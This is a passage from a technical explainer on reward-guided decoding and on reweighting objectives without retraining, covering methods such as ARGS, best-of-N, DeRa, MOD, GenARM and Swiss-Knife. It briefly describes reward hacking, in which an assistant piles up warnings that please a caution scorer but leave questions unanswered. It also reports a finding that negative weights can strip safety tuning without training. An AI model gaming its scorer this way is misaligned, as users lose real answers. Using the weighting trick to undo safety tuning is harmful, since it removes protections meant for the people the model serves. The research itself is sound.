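# Adapting reward-guided generation to changing objectives without retraining

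## Reward-guided generation and its adjustable parts

Reward-guided generation is a family of methods for steering a generative model while it runs. A separate scorer rates complete or partial candidate outputs, and the ratings affect which output the user gets. The generator's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, stay fixed. If the objective changes, the system's operators can change how the scores are used without retraining the generator. Most of the work concerns language models, but related methods exist for diffusion models, which refine random noise over many steps into an image, a molecule or a text.

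### The generator, the scorer and the cost of retraining

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far. The system picks one, usually by a random draw weighted by these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. π0(y|x) is the probability of reply y to prompt x under the base model, the pretrained generator whose parameters stay frozen.

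A reward model takes a prompt and a reply and returns a number. Usually, people compare two replies to the same prompt, and training adjusts the model to minimize −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), where r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Only the difference between two scores enters that formula, so a score of 3 means nothing by itself. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025) uses "reward model" more broadly, to include general-purpose language models acting as judges, hand-written rules, and tools such as compilers. In every case the score is a proxy reward, which estimates the true objective, what the people using the system want.

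The established way to give a language model an objective is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) covers its stages, from instruction tuning through the reward model to rejection sampling and reinforcement learning. RLHF trains the objective into the model's parameters, so a new objective means repeating the expensive part of the training. *ARGS* (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024) criticizes PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm most often used in RLHF, because it is unstable and costly and developers must rerun it whenever the reward model changes. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a later method, skips the separate reward model but still fine-tunes a full copy of the language model, which *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) considers too expensive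 for most users. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) points out that training each person's preferences into the weights is impractical when a company serves one model to millions of people.

### The tilted distribution

The aim is to get replies with higher reward without wrecking what the base model already does well. Suppose there are several reward models r_k, and give each a reward weight w_k, non-negative and summing to one. The combined reward is R(x,y) = Σ w_k r_k(x,y). The task is then to find the distribution p over replies that maximises

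E_p[R(x,y)] − (1/λ) KL(p ‖ π0)

The first term is the average reward of replies drawn from p. The second is a penalty for drifting from the base model π0, measured by KL divergence. This is the average, over replies drawn from p, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each reply is under p than under π0. It is zero when the two distributions agree and large when p favours replies that the base model almost never writes. The guidance strength λ is one over the penalty coefficient, so a larger λ means a smaller penalty for the same drift.

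This problem has an exact solution, and the proof is short. Define

q(y|x) = π0(y|x) exp(λ R(x,y)) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all possible replies, there to make the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives R = (1/λ)(log q − log π0 + log Z). Put that into the objective, and the π0 terms cancel, leaving

(1/λ) log Z(x) − (1/λ) KL(p ‖ q)

The first part does not depend on p. The second is never positive, and it reaches zero only when p equals q. So q, the tilted distribution, is the unique optimum. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives essentially this proof, while *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) reaches the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) adds the corollary that any other distribution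 p falls short of the optimum by exactly KL(p ‖ q)/λ, which can be used to measure how good an approximation is.

None of this began with language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula to the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics and to control theory in the 2000s, and remarks that language model researchers largely rediscovered it. There is also a Bayesian reading, in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022): the base model is the prior and the reward is the evidence. On that reading a change of objective is new evidence against an old prior. (A warning for anyone who goes to the papers: some multiply the reward by their coefficient, as here, and others divide by it, sometimes with the same Greek letter.)

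As an example of the formula, suppose someone asks an assistant whether two painkillers are safe together. The base model has three possible replies: A refers the person to a pharmacist, B gives general guidance and mentions the pharmacist, and C gives specific doses. Their probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A helpfulness scorer gives them 0, 1 and 2, a caution scorer gives them 2, 1 and 0, and λ is 1.

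With equal weights, every reply has a combined reward of 1. The tilt therefore multiplies all three probabilities by the same factor, which cancels when they are divided by Z, so they stay at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the weights change to 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for caution, the combined rewards become 0.4, 1.0 and 1.6. The multipliers exp(R) are then about 1.49, 2.72 and 4.95, and after division by Z the probabilities are about 0.41, 0.37 and 0.22. Reply C's probability more than doubles without any change to the model.

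The average combined reward rises from 0.70 to 0.89, with a KL penalty of 0.10. Always returning C would give a reward of 1.6 but a penalty of log 10, about 2.3, which outweighs the reward at λ = 1. Doubling λ to 2 weakens the penalty relative to the reward, and the probabilities move to roughly 0.22, 0.37 and 0.41.

### Three places for the reward to enter

With three replies, the multiplication can be done by hand. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000^100 possible replies of 100 tokens, too many for any computer to sum over to calculate Z. Practical methods therefore approximate the tilted distribution. They differ mainly in when they apply the reward: at each token, at intervals during generation, or after the replies are complete.

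*Reward-Augmented Decoding* (Deng and Raffel, 2023) guides generation at each token. It appends each of the k most probable next tokens to the text so far, scores the results, and adds β times the score to the token's logit (the raw number that the model turns into a probability). This is the same as multiplying the token's probability by exp(β × reward). The scorer was GPT-2 Small, trained to predict a text's final score from every prefix. To make GPT-2 Large less toxic, Deng and Raffel trained the scorer on two million human-rated comments. Measured by a separate toxicity classifier, the method reached the lowest average maximum toxicity of all those compared, including ones that retrain the generator. Decoding took 3.4 times as much computation on GPT-2 Large, but only about 3% more on the much larger LLaMA 65B, because the scorer stayed small.

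ARGS (Alignment as Reward-Guided Search) applied nearly the same rule to general helpfulness and harmlessness. It scores each token by adding w times the reward to the base model's output for that token, then either takes the top-scoring token or samples from the best k. Khanov and colleagues found that ARGS raised average reward by 19.56% over greedy decoding, but this overstates the improvement because the same reward model guided the decoding and graded the results. A comparison judged by GPT-4, in which ARGS won or tied 64.33% of the time, is somewhat better evidence. Raising w increased average reward up to a point, then reduced it.

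A deeper problem with ARGS is that its reward model was trained only on complete replies. Rashid and colleagues prove that such a model can assign any score to an unfinished reply, because the training loss does not constrain those scores. In the extreme case, it gives zero to every prefix and the whole reward to the last token, so decoding is unguided until the reply is nearly over. They instead train the reward model on prefixes of every length. This beat ARGS in their experiments, but they also show that the result still does not match the tilted distribution over whole replies. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) adds that preference data rarely contain more than a few continuations of any given prefix, so a scorer may still favour openings that lead to poor replies. In an independent evaluation, *Swiss-Knife* (Karmakar, Parvatikar and colleagues, 2026) used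 a language model to judge replies for quality, safety and honesty. ARGS scored 0.685 on the combined measure, below the unguided base model's 0.750.

An exact token-level rule multiplies each token's base probability by the average of exp(λR) over all the ways the base model might finish the reply from there. Estimating this average by writing out completions is very slow. In *Alignment on the Fly*, a talk on her group's work, Huang (2025) reported that a 500-token reply took 14 hours when they completed the text to score each step, and 20 seconds once they had trained a reward model to score tokens directly.

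Best-of-N sampling avoids these problems by scoring only finished replies. It draws N replies from the base model, scores each and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. It needs no gradients and no access to token probabilities. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) shows that, if ties are negligible, the returned reply has a higher proxy reward than a single fresh draw from the base model with probability N/(N+1), which is 80% for N = 4. The same paper gives the KL divergence from the base model as log N − (N−1)/N. In general, that formula is only an upper bound, and *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proposes an estimator for the true value.

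Best-of-N samples from a different distribution than the tilted one. In the painkiller example with weights 0.8 and 0.2, best-of-4 returns A, B and C with probabilities of about 0.13, 0.53 and 0.34, whereas the tilted distribution gives B at most 0.38 for any λ. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) instead draws N replies as before, then picks one at random with probability proportional to exp(λR). As N grows, the output approaches the tilted distribution, but a larger λ needs many more samples. For rewards between 0 and 1, the paper's bound on the remaining KL divergence is about 0.27/N at λ = 1 and about 5,500/N at λ = 10.

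Weighting partial samples falls between these two. *Sampling for Quality* (Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does this with sequential Monte Carlo, an older statistical technique. The system generates a set of replies in parallel, one block of tokens at a time, and after each block multiplies every reply's sampling weight by a factor that depends on its reward so far. When a few replies hold most of the weight, it resamples, copying high-weight replies and dropping low-weight ones. It detects this imbalance using the effective sample size, which is one divided by the sum of the squared normalised weights. Four replies with weights 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, for example, have an effective sample size of about 1.9. With the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B frozen, the method reached 87.8% on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, and 78.4% on MATH500, ahead of a reinforcement learning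 method on both. These benchmarks have fixed objectives with checkable answers, so the results are evidence that the sampler finds high-reward text, but they don't yet show that it copes with a new reward.

### What one can adjust, and when it helps

Across these methods, four kinds of parameter can be adjusted without retraining: the reward weights w_k, the guidance strength λ, the number of samples N, and the sampling weights on replies already drawn. Changing them takes almost no time. In Karmakar and colleagues' system, changing the reward weights adds no delay, and swapping one scorer for another takes 0.05 milliseconds. Generation itself is much slower with guidance, falling from 24.5 tokens per second to 2.13 with three scorers and seven candidates per step. Adjusting the weights also does not guarantee that the output will reflect them. In the same system, the correlation between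 the requested weights and the qualities of the output was 0.21, which was not statistically significant.

Diffusion models have the same settings, and operators can change the objectives or guidance strength between attempts or during one. *When Optimization Meets Human Intent* (2026) cautions that this does not necessarily give users control, since researchers may have fixed the objectives in advance. But retraining a discrete diffusion model for every new reward is resource-intensive, as Kim (2026) observes in *VGAS*.

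Which number to adjust depends on what has changed. Suppose the painkiller assistant moves from a public website to a hospital ward, where the staff want fuller answers. The objectives are the same and both already have scorers, but their relative importance has shifted, so the natural response is to change the reward weights.

If the hospital instead wants replies a twelve-year-old could follow, the objectives themselves have changed. It needs a new scorer, because no mixture of helpfulness and caution measures reading level. The phrase "without retraining" therefore needs a large qualification, since someone must usually have trained a reward model for each objective beforehand. Deng and Raffel used two million rated comments for this, and Khanov and colleagues used a dataset with 112,000 training comparisons. The 0.05 milliseconds above is the time to swap in a scorer that already exists.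 Rules and automatic tools can make this training unnecessary, but Wu notes that such rewards are typically specific to one task.

A change in the inputs is harder to spot because the formula for the tilted distribution still returns an answer, with no sign that anything is wrong. For example, patients might start asking about a drug that came out last month, while the objectives and their weights stay the same. The scorer may inaccurately score replies unlike those it was trained on, and the base model may give good replies almost no probability, which the literature calls a lack of coverage.

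Finally, the staff may observe a failure, such as the assistant piling up warnings that score well on caution but leave the question unanswered. This is reward hacking, in which the proxy reward rises while the true objective falls. The hospital's goals have not changed, but its staff have learned of a flaw in the scorer since they set the weights. They can lower λ or N to rely on the scorer less, or add a second scorer that penalises the pattern, if they can describe it well enough to build one.

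## Giving several fixed rewards new weights

When only the reward weights change, as when the hospital staff want fuller answers, developers can simply recompute the combined reward R and steer by the new total. Sometimes, though, they instead have several copies of the base model, each already fine-tuned for one reward. In principle, they can combine these copies, for any choice of weights, into the model that training on the weighted reward would have produced.

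### The mixing identity

Call the copy fine-tuned for reward r_k the policy π_k (a policy is a model regarded as a rule for choosing outputs). Suppose training went perfectly, so that each policy is the base model tilted by its own reward, all at the same guidance strength:

π_k(y|x) = π0(y|x) exp(λ r_k(x,y)) / Z_k(x)

Raise each policy to the power of its weight and multiply the results together:

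Π π_k^{w_k} = π0^{Σ w_k} · exp(λ Σ w_k r_k) / Π Z_k^{w_k}

The weights sum to one, so π0 appears to the first power. The Z terms depend on the prompt but not on the reply, so they cancel when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one. The result is π0 tilted by the weighted reward.

This holds in the painkiller example. Tilting the base model by helpfulness alone gives replies A, B and C probabilities of about 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. Tilting it by caution alone gives 0.83, 0.15 and 0.02. Raising the helpful probabilities to the power 0.8 and the cautious ones to the power 0.2, then multiplying and rescaling, gives 0.41, 0.37 and 0.22, the same probabilities the weighted scores gave. An ordinary weighted average of the two policies would give C a higher probability, 0.28, because averaging lowers a reply's probability less when one policy makes that reply very unlikely.

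The identity requires a common base model and a common λ. If the policies have different strengths λ_k, the product is tilted by Σ w_k λ_k r_k, so doubling a policy's strength doubles the effective weight of its reward. If the weights sum to s ≠ 1, an extra factor of π0^{1−s} corrects the formula. Weights that don't sum to 1 are useful even with a single policy.

### DeRa: one policy, adjustable strength

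Multiplying policies over whole replies is intractable for the same reason that computing Z is. Three methods from 2024 established the practical alternative of multiplying the policies one token at a time.

Decoding-time realignment, or DeRa, needs only a base model, π_0, and one policy fine-tuned from it, π_1. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) shows that π_0 · (π_1/π_0)^s, once normalised, is the base model tilted by the policy's reward at strength sλ. (The paper writes λ for the exponent, but here λ is the guidance strength.) To generate a token, the system runs both models on the text so far, adds s times the policy's logits to (1−s) times the base model's, converts the sum into probabilities and samples. Setting s to 0 gives the base model, and 1 gives the policy. Values above 1 extrapolate to a stronger tilt than the policy was trained with.

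Running two models doubles the decoding time and the memory. Averaging the two models' parameters would avoid this, but Liu and colleagues found that it gave worse results.

The researchers also retrained the model at each strength and compared the results with DeRa's. In a toy task, they gave a small summariser a reward of 0 for summaries between 40 and 50 units long and −1 for all others. DeRa's rewards and distribution of lengths were both close to those of the retrained models. In a more realistic test on summaries of Reddit posts, they varied s from 0.5 to 10 and used Google's PaLM 2 model to judge the replies to 1,000 queries. DeRa's win rates again tracked those of the retrained models, even at s above 1, where there was less reason to expect it. Stronger settings won more often, which showed that the original policy was too close to the base model, and retraining confirmed this.

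Extrapolation has a limit, though. When the task was to rewrite arguments for and against student debt relief as prose, the model invented claims at a very low s and produced a faithful version at s = 2. At s = 5 it copied the arguments word for word, with stray characters between them. This is only one example, so it doesn't establish where the limit generally lies. Liu and colleagues suggest using DeRa to find a good strength and then retraining once at that value, which avoids doubling the computation for every reply. This is sensible if the objective won't change afterwards, but it gives up the ability to adjust the strength for each user or prompt.

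### MOD: one policy per objective

Multi-objective decoding (MOD), described by Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, applies the full identity. It combines one fine-tuned model per objective according to a set of weights, and needs no reward model during generation. The models can differ in size, but they must split text into tokens in the same way. At each step, every model computes its next-token probabilities, and the system picks the token with the highest Π π_k^{w_k}, which is equivalent to picking the one with the highest weighted sum of the models' logits. All the models have to be in memory at once. Shi and colleagues reduce memory use with adapters, small sets of extra parameters attached to one shared model.

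Shi and colleagues compared MOD mainly with rewarded soups, a method that averages the parameters of the fine-tuned models and runs the resulting model. MOD's overall reward was 12.8% higher than that of rewarded soups when helpfulness, harmlessness and humour had equal weights. Compared with reinforcement learning repeated for every choice of weights, MOD did generally better on Reddit summaries and worse at trading harmlessness against humour. These scores came from reward models, and Shi and colleagues concede that higher reward is not a complete argument for a method.

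A further experiment used ordinary benchmarks. It combined a 7-billion-parameter model tuned for code with two 13-billion-parameter models, one tuned for safety and the other for general answer quality. With weights of 0.75, 0.1 and 0.15, the combination scored 45.1 on a coding test, ahead of the code model's own 41.7, and 44 on grade-school mathematics, where the code model scored 33. But with roughly equal weights the coding score was only 22.0, and the worst of the three models scored 26.2 by itself. So a third of the weight on coding did not buy a third of the code model's advantage. It bought less than nothing. Anyone who sets such weights by intuition should test the result. (The code model also had no reward-based training, so the identity applies to it only loosely.)

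The weights can be negative. With a weight of 2 on a model tuned for helpfulness and −1 on one tuned for safety, the harmlessness score fell from −8.3 to −12.0. With weights of 5 and −4, it fell to −14.9. Asked about burning down a house, the combined model gave an enthusiastic answer, while averaging the models' parameters with the same weights produced a single word repeated over and over. This is good evidence that the weights have a real effect on the output. It also means that anyone with a safety-tuned model and the matching helpful one can remove the effect of safety tuning without training anything.

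Two pieces of theory explain when the combination should work. Combining policies depends on the KL penalty for drifting from the base model. Without it, each policy would put all its probability on the reply its reward scores highest, and the policies would contain no information about compromises. Shi and colleagues give an example with four replies. Each of two rewards gives its highest score to a different reply, which the other reward scores at −1. Of the remaining two replies, one scores 0.5 on both rewards and the other scores 0 on both. Swapping the scores of these two replies would leave both policies unchanged, so no method of combining the policies could identify the better compromise. The KL penalty keeps each policy's probability spread across the replies, so the probabilities still reflect how its reward ranks the runners-up.

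The other result covers imperfectly trained policies. If each policy's log-probability for every reply is within ε of the ideal one, mixing the policies lowers the penalised reward by at most 2·exp(C)·ε, where C bounds how far the policies have moved from the base model. Shi and colleagues treat C as a small constant. The bound is about 5.4ε at C = 1 but nearly 300ε at C = 5, so it is weak for heavily tuned models. It also applies to mixing whole replies, not tokens.

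### GenARM: small reward models in place of policies

Fine-tuning a full copy of a 70-billion-parameter model for each objective is expensive. Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, instead train a smaller reward model for each objective, built so that it scores tokens directly. Its score for a reply is a sum of log-probabilities,

r(x,y) = Σ_t log π_r(y_t | x, y_{<t})

where π_r is a language model and y_{<t} is the text before token t. Training uses the usual pairs of preferred and rejected replies. This form looks restrictive, since an arbitrary reward need not be a log-probability, but it costs nothing in principle. Take any reward and subtract the logarithm of Σ exp(r), summed over all possible replies to the prompt. The result is a log-probability. The subtracted amount is the same for every reply to that prompt, so neither the preferences nor the tilted distribution changes.

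To generate a token, the system multiplies the base model's probability for each candidate token by each reward model's probability raised to the power λw_k. Each model runs once per token. With a base model and a reward model of 7 billion parameters each, generating 128 tokens took 7.28 seconds on one graphics card. ARGS took 7.74 seconds, and a method that samples short continuations to score each candidate token took 130.53 seconds.

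GPT-4 judged replies to 300 prompts and chose GenARM's over ARGS's 65% of the time. GenARM roughly tied with DPO, which fine-tunes the generator itself, winning 48.0% of comparisons and losing 45.1%. Xu and colleagues also used a 7-billion-parameter reward model to guide a 70-billion-parameter generator, which closed more than 70% of the gap between the generator and its DPO-trained version. When objectives change, each new reward can therefore require only a small training run, even if the generator is large.

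For reweighting, Xu and colleagues trained one reward model for helpfulness and one for harmlessness and varied the exponents. GPT-4 judged the results on 500 prompts, and the trade-offs were better than those of rewarded soups and comparable to those of reinforcement learning repeated for each weighting. However, the helpfulness exponent ran from 0 to 1 while the harmlessness exponent ran from 5 to 0, so they had in effect chosen by hand to trade five units of the harmlessness exponent for each unit of the helpfulness exponent.

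Each added objective also requires running another reward model. *PARM* (2025) instead uses a single reward model that takes the preferences into account. *UniARM* (2026) explains that PARM uses the requested weights to mix parts of this model's parameters, whereas GenARM mixes the outputs of separate models.

### The error from mixing token by token

DeRa, MOD and GenARM rescale the probabilities at every token, while the identity rescales them once, over whole replies. The two procedures give different results, even for replies of only two tokens.

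Suppose two policies both start with *a* or *b*, with probability 0.5 each. After *a*, one policy gives *c* probability 0.9 and *d* probability 0.1, and the other gives the reverse. After *b*, both give *c* and *d* 0.5 each. Mixing the policies equally over whole sequences means multiplying the square roots of their probabilities, so *ac* gets √(0.45 × 0.05) = 0.15, and *ad* gets the same. The sequences *bc* and *bd* get 0.25 each. These add up to 0.8, and the sequences that begin with *a* account for 0.3 of it, so the correct probability of starting with *a* is 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375. A token-level method uses only the first-token probabilities, which are the same in both policies, so it starts with *a* with probability 0.5.

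Token-level mixing leaves out how closely the policies' probabilities match for what follows each opening. After a, the mixed probabilities of c and d are √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3 each, for a total of 0.6. After b, they add up to 1. Multiplying each opening's 0.5 by its own sum gives 0.3 for a and 0.5 for b, which rescale to 0.375 and 0.625. In general, the exact rule multiplies every token's mixed probability by such a sum over all possible continuations. With non-negative weights, the sum never exceeds 1, and it reaches 1 only where the policies' probabilities are identical. Omitting it therefore gives too much probability to openings after which the policies differ more.

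In the painkiller case, "The usual dose is" might be such an opening. The helpful policy would continue with a number and the cautious one by referring the user to a pharmacist, so no continuation would be likely under both. A token-level mixture can generate this opening and then have to complete the sentence with text that is unlikely under at least one policy.

How much this matters in practice is an open question. DeRa's close match with retrained models suggests the error can be small, but DeRa mixes a model with a fine-tuned version of itself, and these two probably disagree less than policies trained for competing goals. Shi and colleagues list token-level decoding among the limitations of MOD, which also adds a separate error by always choosing the top token. GenARM's proof that its reward models can represent any reward doesn't settle the question, because it applies to whole replies.

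### Mixing the steps of a diffusion model

Diffusion models avoid part of this difficulty. At each denoising step, the model draws a slightly cleaner image from a Gaussian distribution, a bell curve with some mean μ_k and variance σ_k². Raising Gaussians to powers and multiplying them gives another Gaussian, so there is no vocabulary to sum over. Zhang, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Step-level Denoising-time Diffusion Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, combine one fine-tuned model per reward in this way:

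1/σ² = Σ w_k/σ_k²  and  μ = σ² Σ w_k μ_k/σ_k²

If the variances are equal, the new mean is the weighted average of the old ones. If they are unequal, the new mean shifts from that average toward the mean of the model with the narrower distribution. For example, two equally weighted models with means of 2 and 6 and variances of 1 and 4 combine to a mean of 2.8, below the weighted average of 4.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the formula is exact for an objective that they define one step at a time. The objective scores each step by how much it raises the expected final reward, assuming that the pretrained model carries out all the remaining steps, minus a KL penalty for departing from the pretrained model. Separately trained models combine without error because the expectation of a weighted sum of rewards is the weighted sum of their expectations. Zhang and colleagues contrast the formula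 with earlier methods for diffusion models, which drop terms whose effect is hard to estimate.

The tilted distribution over finished images instead requires the average of exp(λR) over the ways the image might turn out, and the average of an exponential doesn't split up by objective. The formula therefore exactly solves a related problem rather than this one. It also assumes that every model reached the optimum for its own reward, which real training only approaches. Zhang and colleagues report that their method beats earlier ones on the image generator Stable Diffusion across a range of weights. The method is appealing in practice because it needs no access to the rewards or their gradients once the models exist.

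### What a weighted sum can never select

Best-of-N and similar methods don't mix tokens or denoising steps, but picking the candidate with the highest weighted sum of rewards can exclude a balanced candidate whatever the weights. Suppose three candidates score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45) on two rewards. With weights w and 1−w, their weighted sums are w, 1−w and 0.45. Either w or 1−w is always at least 0.5, so the third candidate is never picked.

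If each candidate is plotted by its two rewards, a weighted sum can select only candidates on the edge of the convex hull, the shape made by stretching a band around all the points. The balanced candidate sits just inside the line between the two extremes, so no value of w selects it. If it had scored 0.55 on both rewards, it would have won for any w between 0.45 and 0.55.

This behaviour is arguably correct if the staff value the two rewards at a fixed rate of exchange, because 0.45 of each is then worth less than all of one. But people who ask for equal weights often want a reply that is decent on both counts, and no weights can specify that. In the painkiller example, reply B scores 1 on both helpfulness and caution. If it had scored 0.9 on both, no weights would have selected it, and changing them would have switched the assistant straight from "ask a pharmacist" to specific doses.

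Choosing the candidate with the highest minimum score does select the balanced one. Sampling also reduces the problem. With equal base probabilities, equal weights and λ = 1, the tilted distribution gives the (0.45, 0.45) candidate a 32% chance of being selected, though this falls to 23% at λ = 10.

### Equal weights, unequal influence

Another weakness of weights, shared by nearly every method that adds up scores, is that separately trained scorers have no common unit. Suppose the caution scorer gave replies A, B and C scores of 0.2, 0.1 and 0 instead of the earlier 2, 1 and 0. It would still rank the replies in the same order, but at equal weights the combined rewards would be 0.1, 0.55 and 1.0, so reply C, the one with specific doses, would win. To restore the three-way tie, the staff would have to raise the weight on caution to 0.91.

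Karmakar and colleagues prove that, in general, a scorer's influence on the ranking is proportional to w_k times the standard deviation of its scores among the candidates. They propose candidate-batch normalisation, which subtracts each scorer's average over the current candidates and divides by its standard deviation before applying the weights. Each scorer's influence is then proportional to its weight. In the example, helpfulness becomes −1.22, 0 and 1.22, and caution becomes 1.22, 0 and −1.22, whichever scale caution started on, so equal weights produce a tie again. Normalising does not change which candidates can win under some choice of weights, so the balanced candidate that loses at every setting still loses.

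There is a price, which follows from the formula. If seven candidates are all about equally honest, the honesty scorer's tiny differences may be noise, and dividing by their standard deviation inflates that noise to full size. A reply's normalised score also depends on the other replies in the batch, so the system no longer has one fixed reward R to tilt by. A hand-set exchange rate like the one in GenARM avoids both problems but has to be found again for each new scorer. (Particle methods, which let reward decide which samples survive, are sensitive to scale as well.)

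### Swiss-Knife: a full test of adjustable weights

Karmakar and colleagues built their system, Swiss-Knife, around this normalisation. At each step of writing a reply, a small drafting model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, proposes seven continuations. Three adapters on a frozen Qwen2.5-7B model score them for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. An adapter's score is how much more probable the text is with the adapter than without it, averaged per token.

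The system normalises the scores, applies the weights and runs a five-round tournament that compares candidates in pairs. Candidates gain or lose rating points, as chess players do. The text's probability under the drafting model counts for half of each comparison. The system then picks the continuation at random, with better ratings and scores giving a candidate a higher chance.

The test used 120 prompts, 40 for each objective, at seven weight settings: all the weight on one objective, half on each of two, or a third on each of the three. Each method therefore produced 840 replies. A larger Qwen model graded them for quality, safety and honesty. The summary score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the three grades, so it drops sharply if any one of them is low.

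| Method | Quality | Safety | Honesty | F1 | Range of F1 across weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss-Knife | 0.800 | 0.964 | 0.677 | 0.797 | 0.028 |
| Unguided 7B model | 0.696 | 0.975 | 0.651 | 0.750 | 0.030 |
| Best-of-7 | 0.674 | 0.977 | 0.651 | 0.742 | 0.022 |
| Rewarded soups | 0.650 | 0.964 | 0.602 | 0.708 | 0.220 |
| ARGS | 0.607 | 0.972 | 0.586 | 0.685 | 0.035 |
| MOD | 0.348 | 0.991 | 0.410 | 0.474 | 0.048 |

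Swiss-Knife had the highest F1 at all seven settings. It also refused slightly fewer prompts than the unguided model, 27.5% against 29.9%. However, the 3-billion-parameter drafting model generates Swiss-Knife's text, while the unguided baseline is the 7-billion-parameter model that only helps to score it. Some of the gain from 0.750 to 0.797 may therefore come from using a different model to generate the text, and the comparison doesn't include a run of the drafting model by itself.

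MOD's poor result is also weak evidence against the method. When all the weight is on helpfulness, MOD and rewarded soups should both reduce to the same helpfulness-tuned model, assuming they used the same adapters. Yet at that setting MOD received a quality grade of 0.363 and rewarded soups received 0.714, so something other than the mixing rule must account for the gap.

To test normalisation, Karmakar and colleagues removed it and repeated the sweep on half the prompts. F1, this time averaged over individual replies, fell by 0.217, from 0.741 to 0.524. Honesty fell by 0.246 and quality by 0.196, while safety barely changed. This pattern is expected from the spreads of the scores, which had typical standard deviations of 0.0050 for harmlessness, 0.0035 for helpfulness and 0.0008 for honesty. Without normalisation, the honesty adapter therefore had only about 9% of the influence at equal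 weights.

The same drafting model wrote the text in both runs, so this is the cleaner of the two results. It still overstates the effect of unequal spreads, because the experiment removed normalisation everywhere, including where the system balances the tournament ratings against the adapters' scores. Without normalisation there, the ratings outweighed the scores by about 500 to 1, and the weights had almost no effect on the final choice.

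Two smaller experiments used 125 prompts designed to test harmlessness. The full tournament had an average toxicity grade of 0.047, compared with 0.089 for a version that settled each match by score alone, though Karmakar and colleagues warn that evasive answers may explain part of the difference. The system also estimates how uncertain each score is and uses the estimate to moderate the matches. Shuffling these estimates among the candidates made no detectable difference, but setting them all to zero made results slightly worse. So the estimates helped by making every match less decisive, not by identifying which scores to distrust.

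The last column of the table matters most for changing objectives. Swiss-Knife's F1 varied by 0.028 across the settings, about as much as the unguided model's, which varied by 0.030 purely by chance because that model doesn't use the weights. The separate grades, whose changes could cancel out in F1, hardly follow the weights either. Across all three objectives and seven settings, the correlation between requested weights and achieved grades was a weak 0.21 (p = 0.356). With all the weight on honesty, the honesty grade was 0.649, the lowest of the seven. Users couldn't rely on these weights to make a reply more honest, though Karmakar and colleagues acknowledge that seven settings are too few to rule out a modest effect.

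The final random choice may be one reason. Its temperature, which controls how random it is, was 8. If seven candidates have evenly spaced scores and the ratings agree with them, the best candidate is chosen only about 23% of the time under the published settings, compared with 14% by chance. Lowering the temperature might give the weights more effect, at the risk of following the scorers' mistakes more closely.

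Rewarded soups, by contrast, did respond. Moving all the weight from helpfulness to harmlessness raised its safety grade from 0.910 to 0.998 and cut its quality grade from 0.714 to 0.408. Someone who puts all the weight on harmlessness has asked for something close to this, though Karmakar and colleagues treat it as a collapse, and for most users it would be. A summary score that rewards balance at every setting favours systems that ignore the requested weights, so it can't measure how well the weights control the output. The comparison also used only Qwen models, both to write the replies and to judge them. When the judge graded identical replies twice, its helpfulness grades differed by 0.167 on average, though averaging over hundreds of replies removes much of that noise.

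Changing the objectives is almost instant, but generation is slow. At 2.13 tokens per second, less than a tenth of the unguided speed, a 500-token reply takes nearly four minutes instead of 20 seconds. A thousand such replies, written one after another, take about 60 extra hours. Even with a single adapter, the speed is only 4.83 tokens per second. The delay may be acceptable if the hospital changes its priorities every hour, but if it changes them twice a year, fine-tuning a model for the new weights would probably take less time overall.

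## Changing the weights while a response is being written

Fixed weights, whether on scorers or fine-tuned models, don't change as a reply is written. Suppose the hospital gives helpfulness and caution equal weight, and the assistant opens with four sentences of warnings. A fifth warning is still rewarded as much as the first. A weighted sum also doesn't reward balance between the objectives. To favour a balanced reply, the system has to track how well the text so far serves each objective and shift weight to whichever is behind.

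### RMOD: weighting the worst-served objective

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, take no weights from the user at all. Their method, RMOD, writes a reply in blocks of tokens. Before each block it looks for the probability distribution p over possible next blocks that solves

max_p min_w  λ Σ w_k V_k(p) − KL(p ‖ π0)

V_k(p) is the average final score on objective k if the next block comes from p and the base model then finishes the reply unaided. The inner minimum selects the weights that make the total as low as possible. Since the weights sum to one, all the weight goes to the objective with the lowest V_k, and the only way to raise the total is to improve that objective.

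RMOD still needs a trained value function for each objective because ordinary reward models are unreliable on unfinished replies. To train these functions, Son and colleagues had the base model write 4 or 16 replies to each training prompt and scored them with existing reward models. Each value function then learned to predict the final score from every prefix of a reply.

The problem has the same solution with max and min in the opposite order, because the total is linear in the weights and concave in p. For any given weights, the best p is the tilted distribution with V_k in place of the reward. Substituting that back leaves a problem in the weights alone, which is to minimise

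log E_{z∼π0} [ exp(λ Σ w_k V_k(z)) ]

where z is a block drawn from the base model. This function is convex, so it has no false minima, and it has only as many unknowns as there are objectives.

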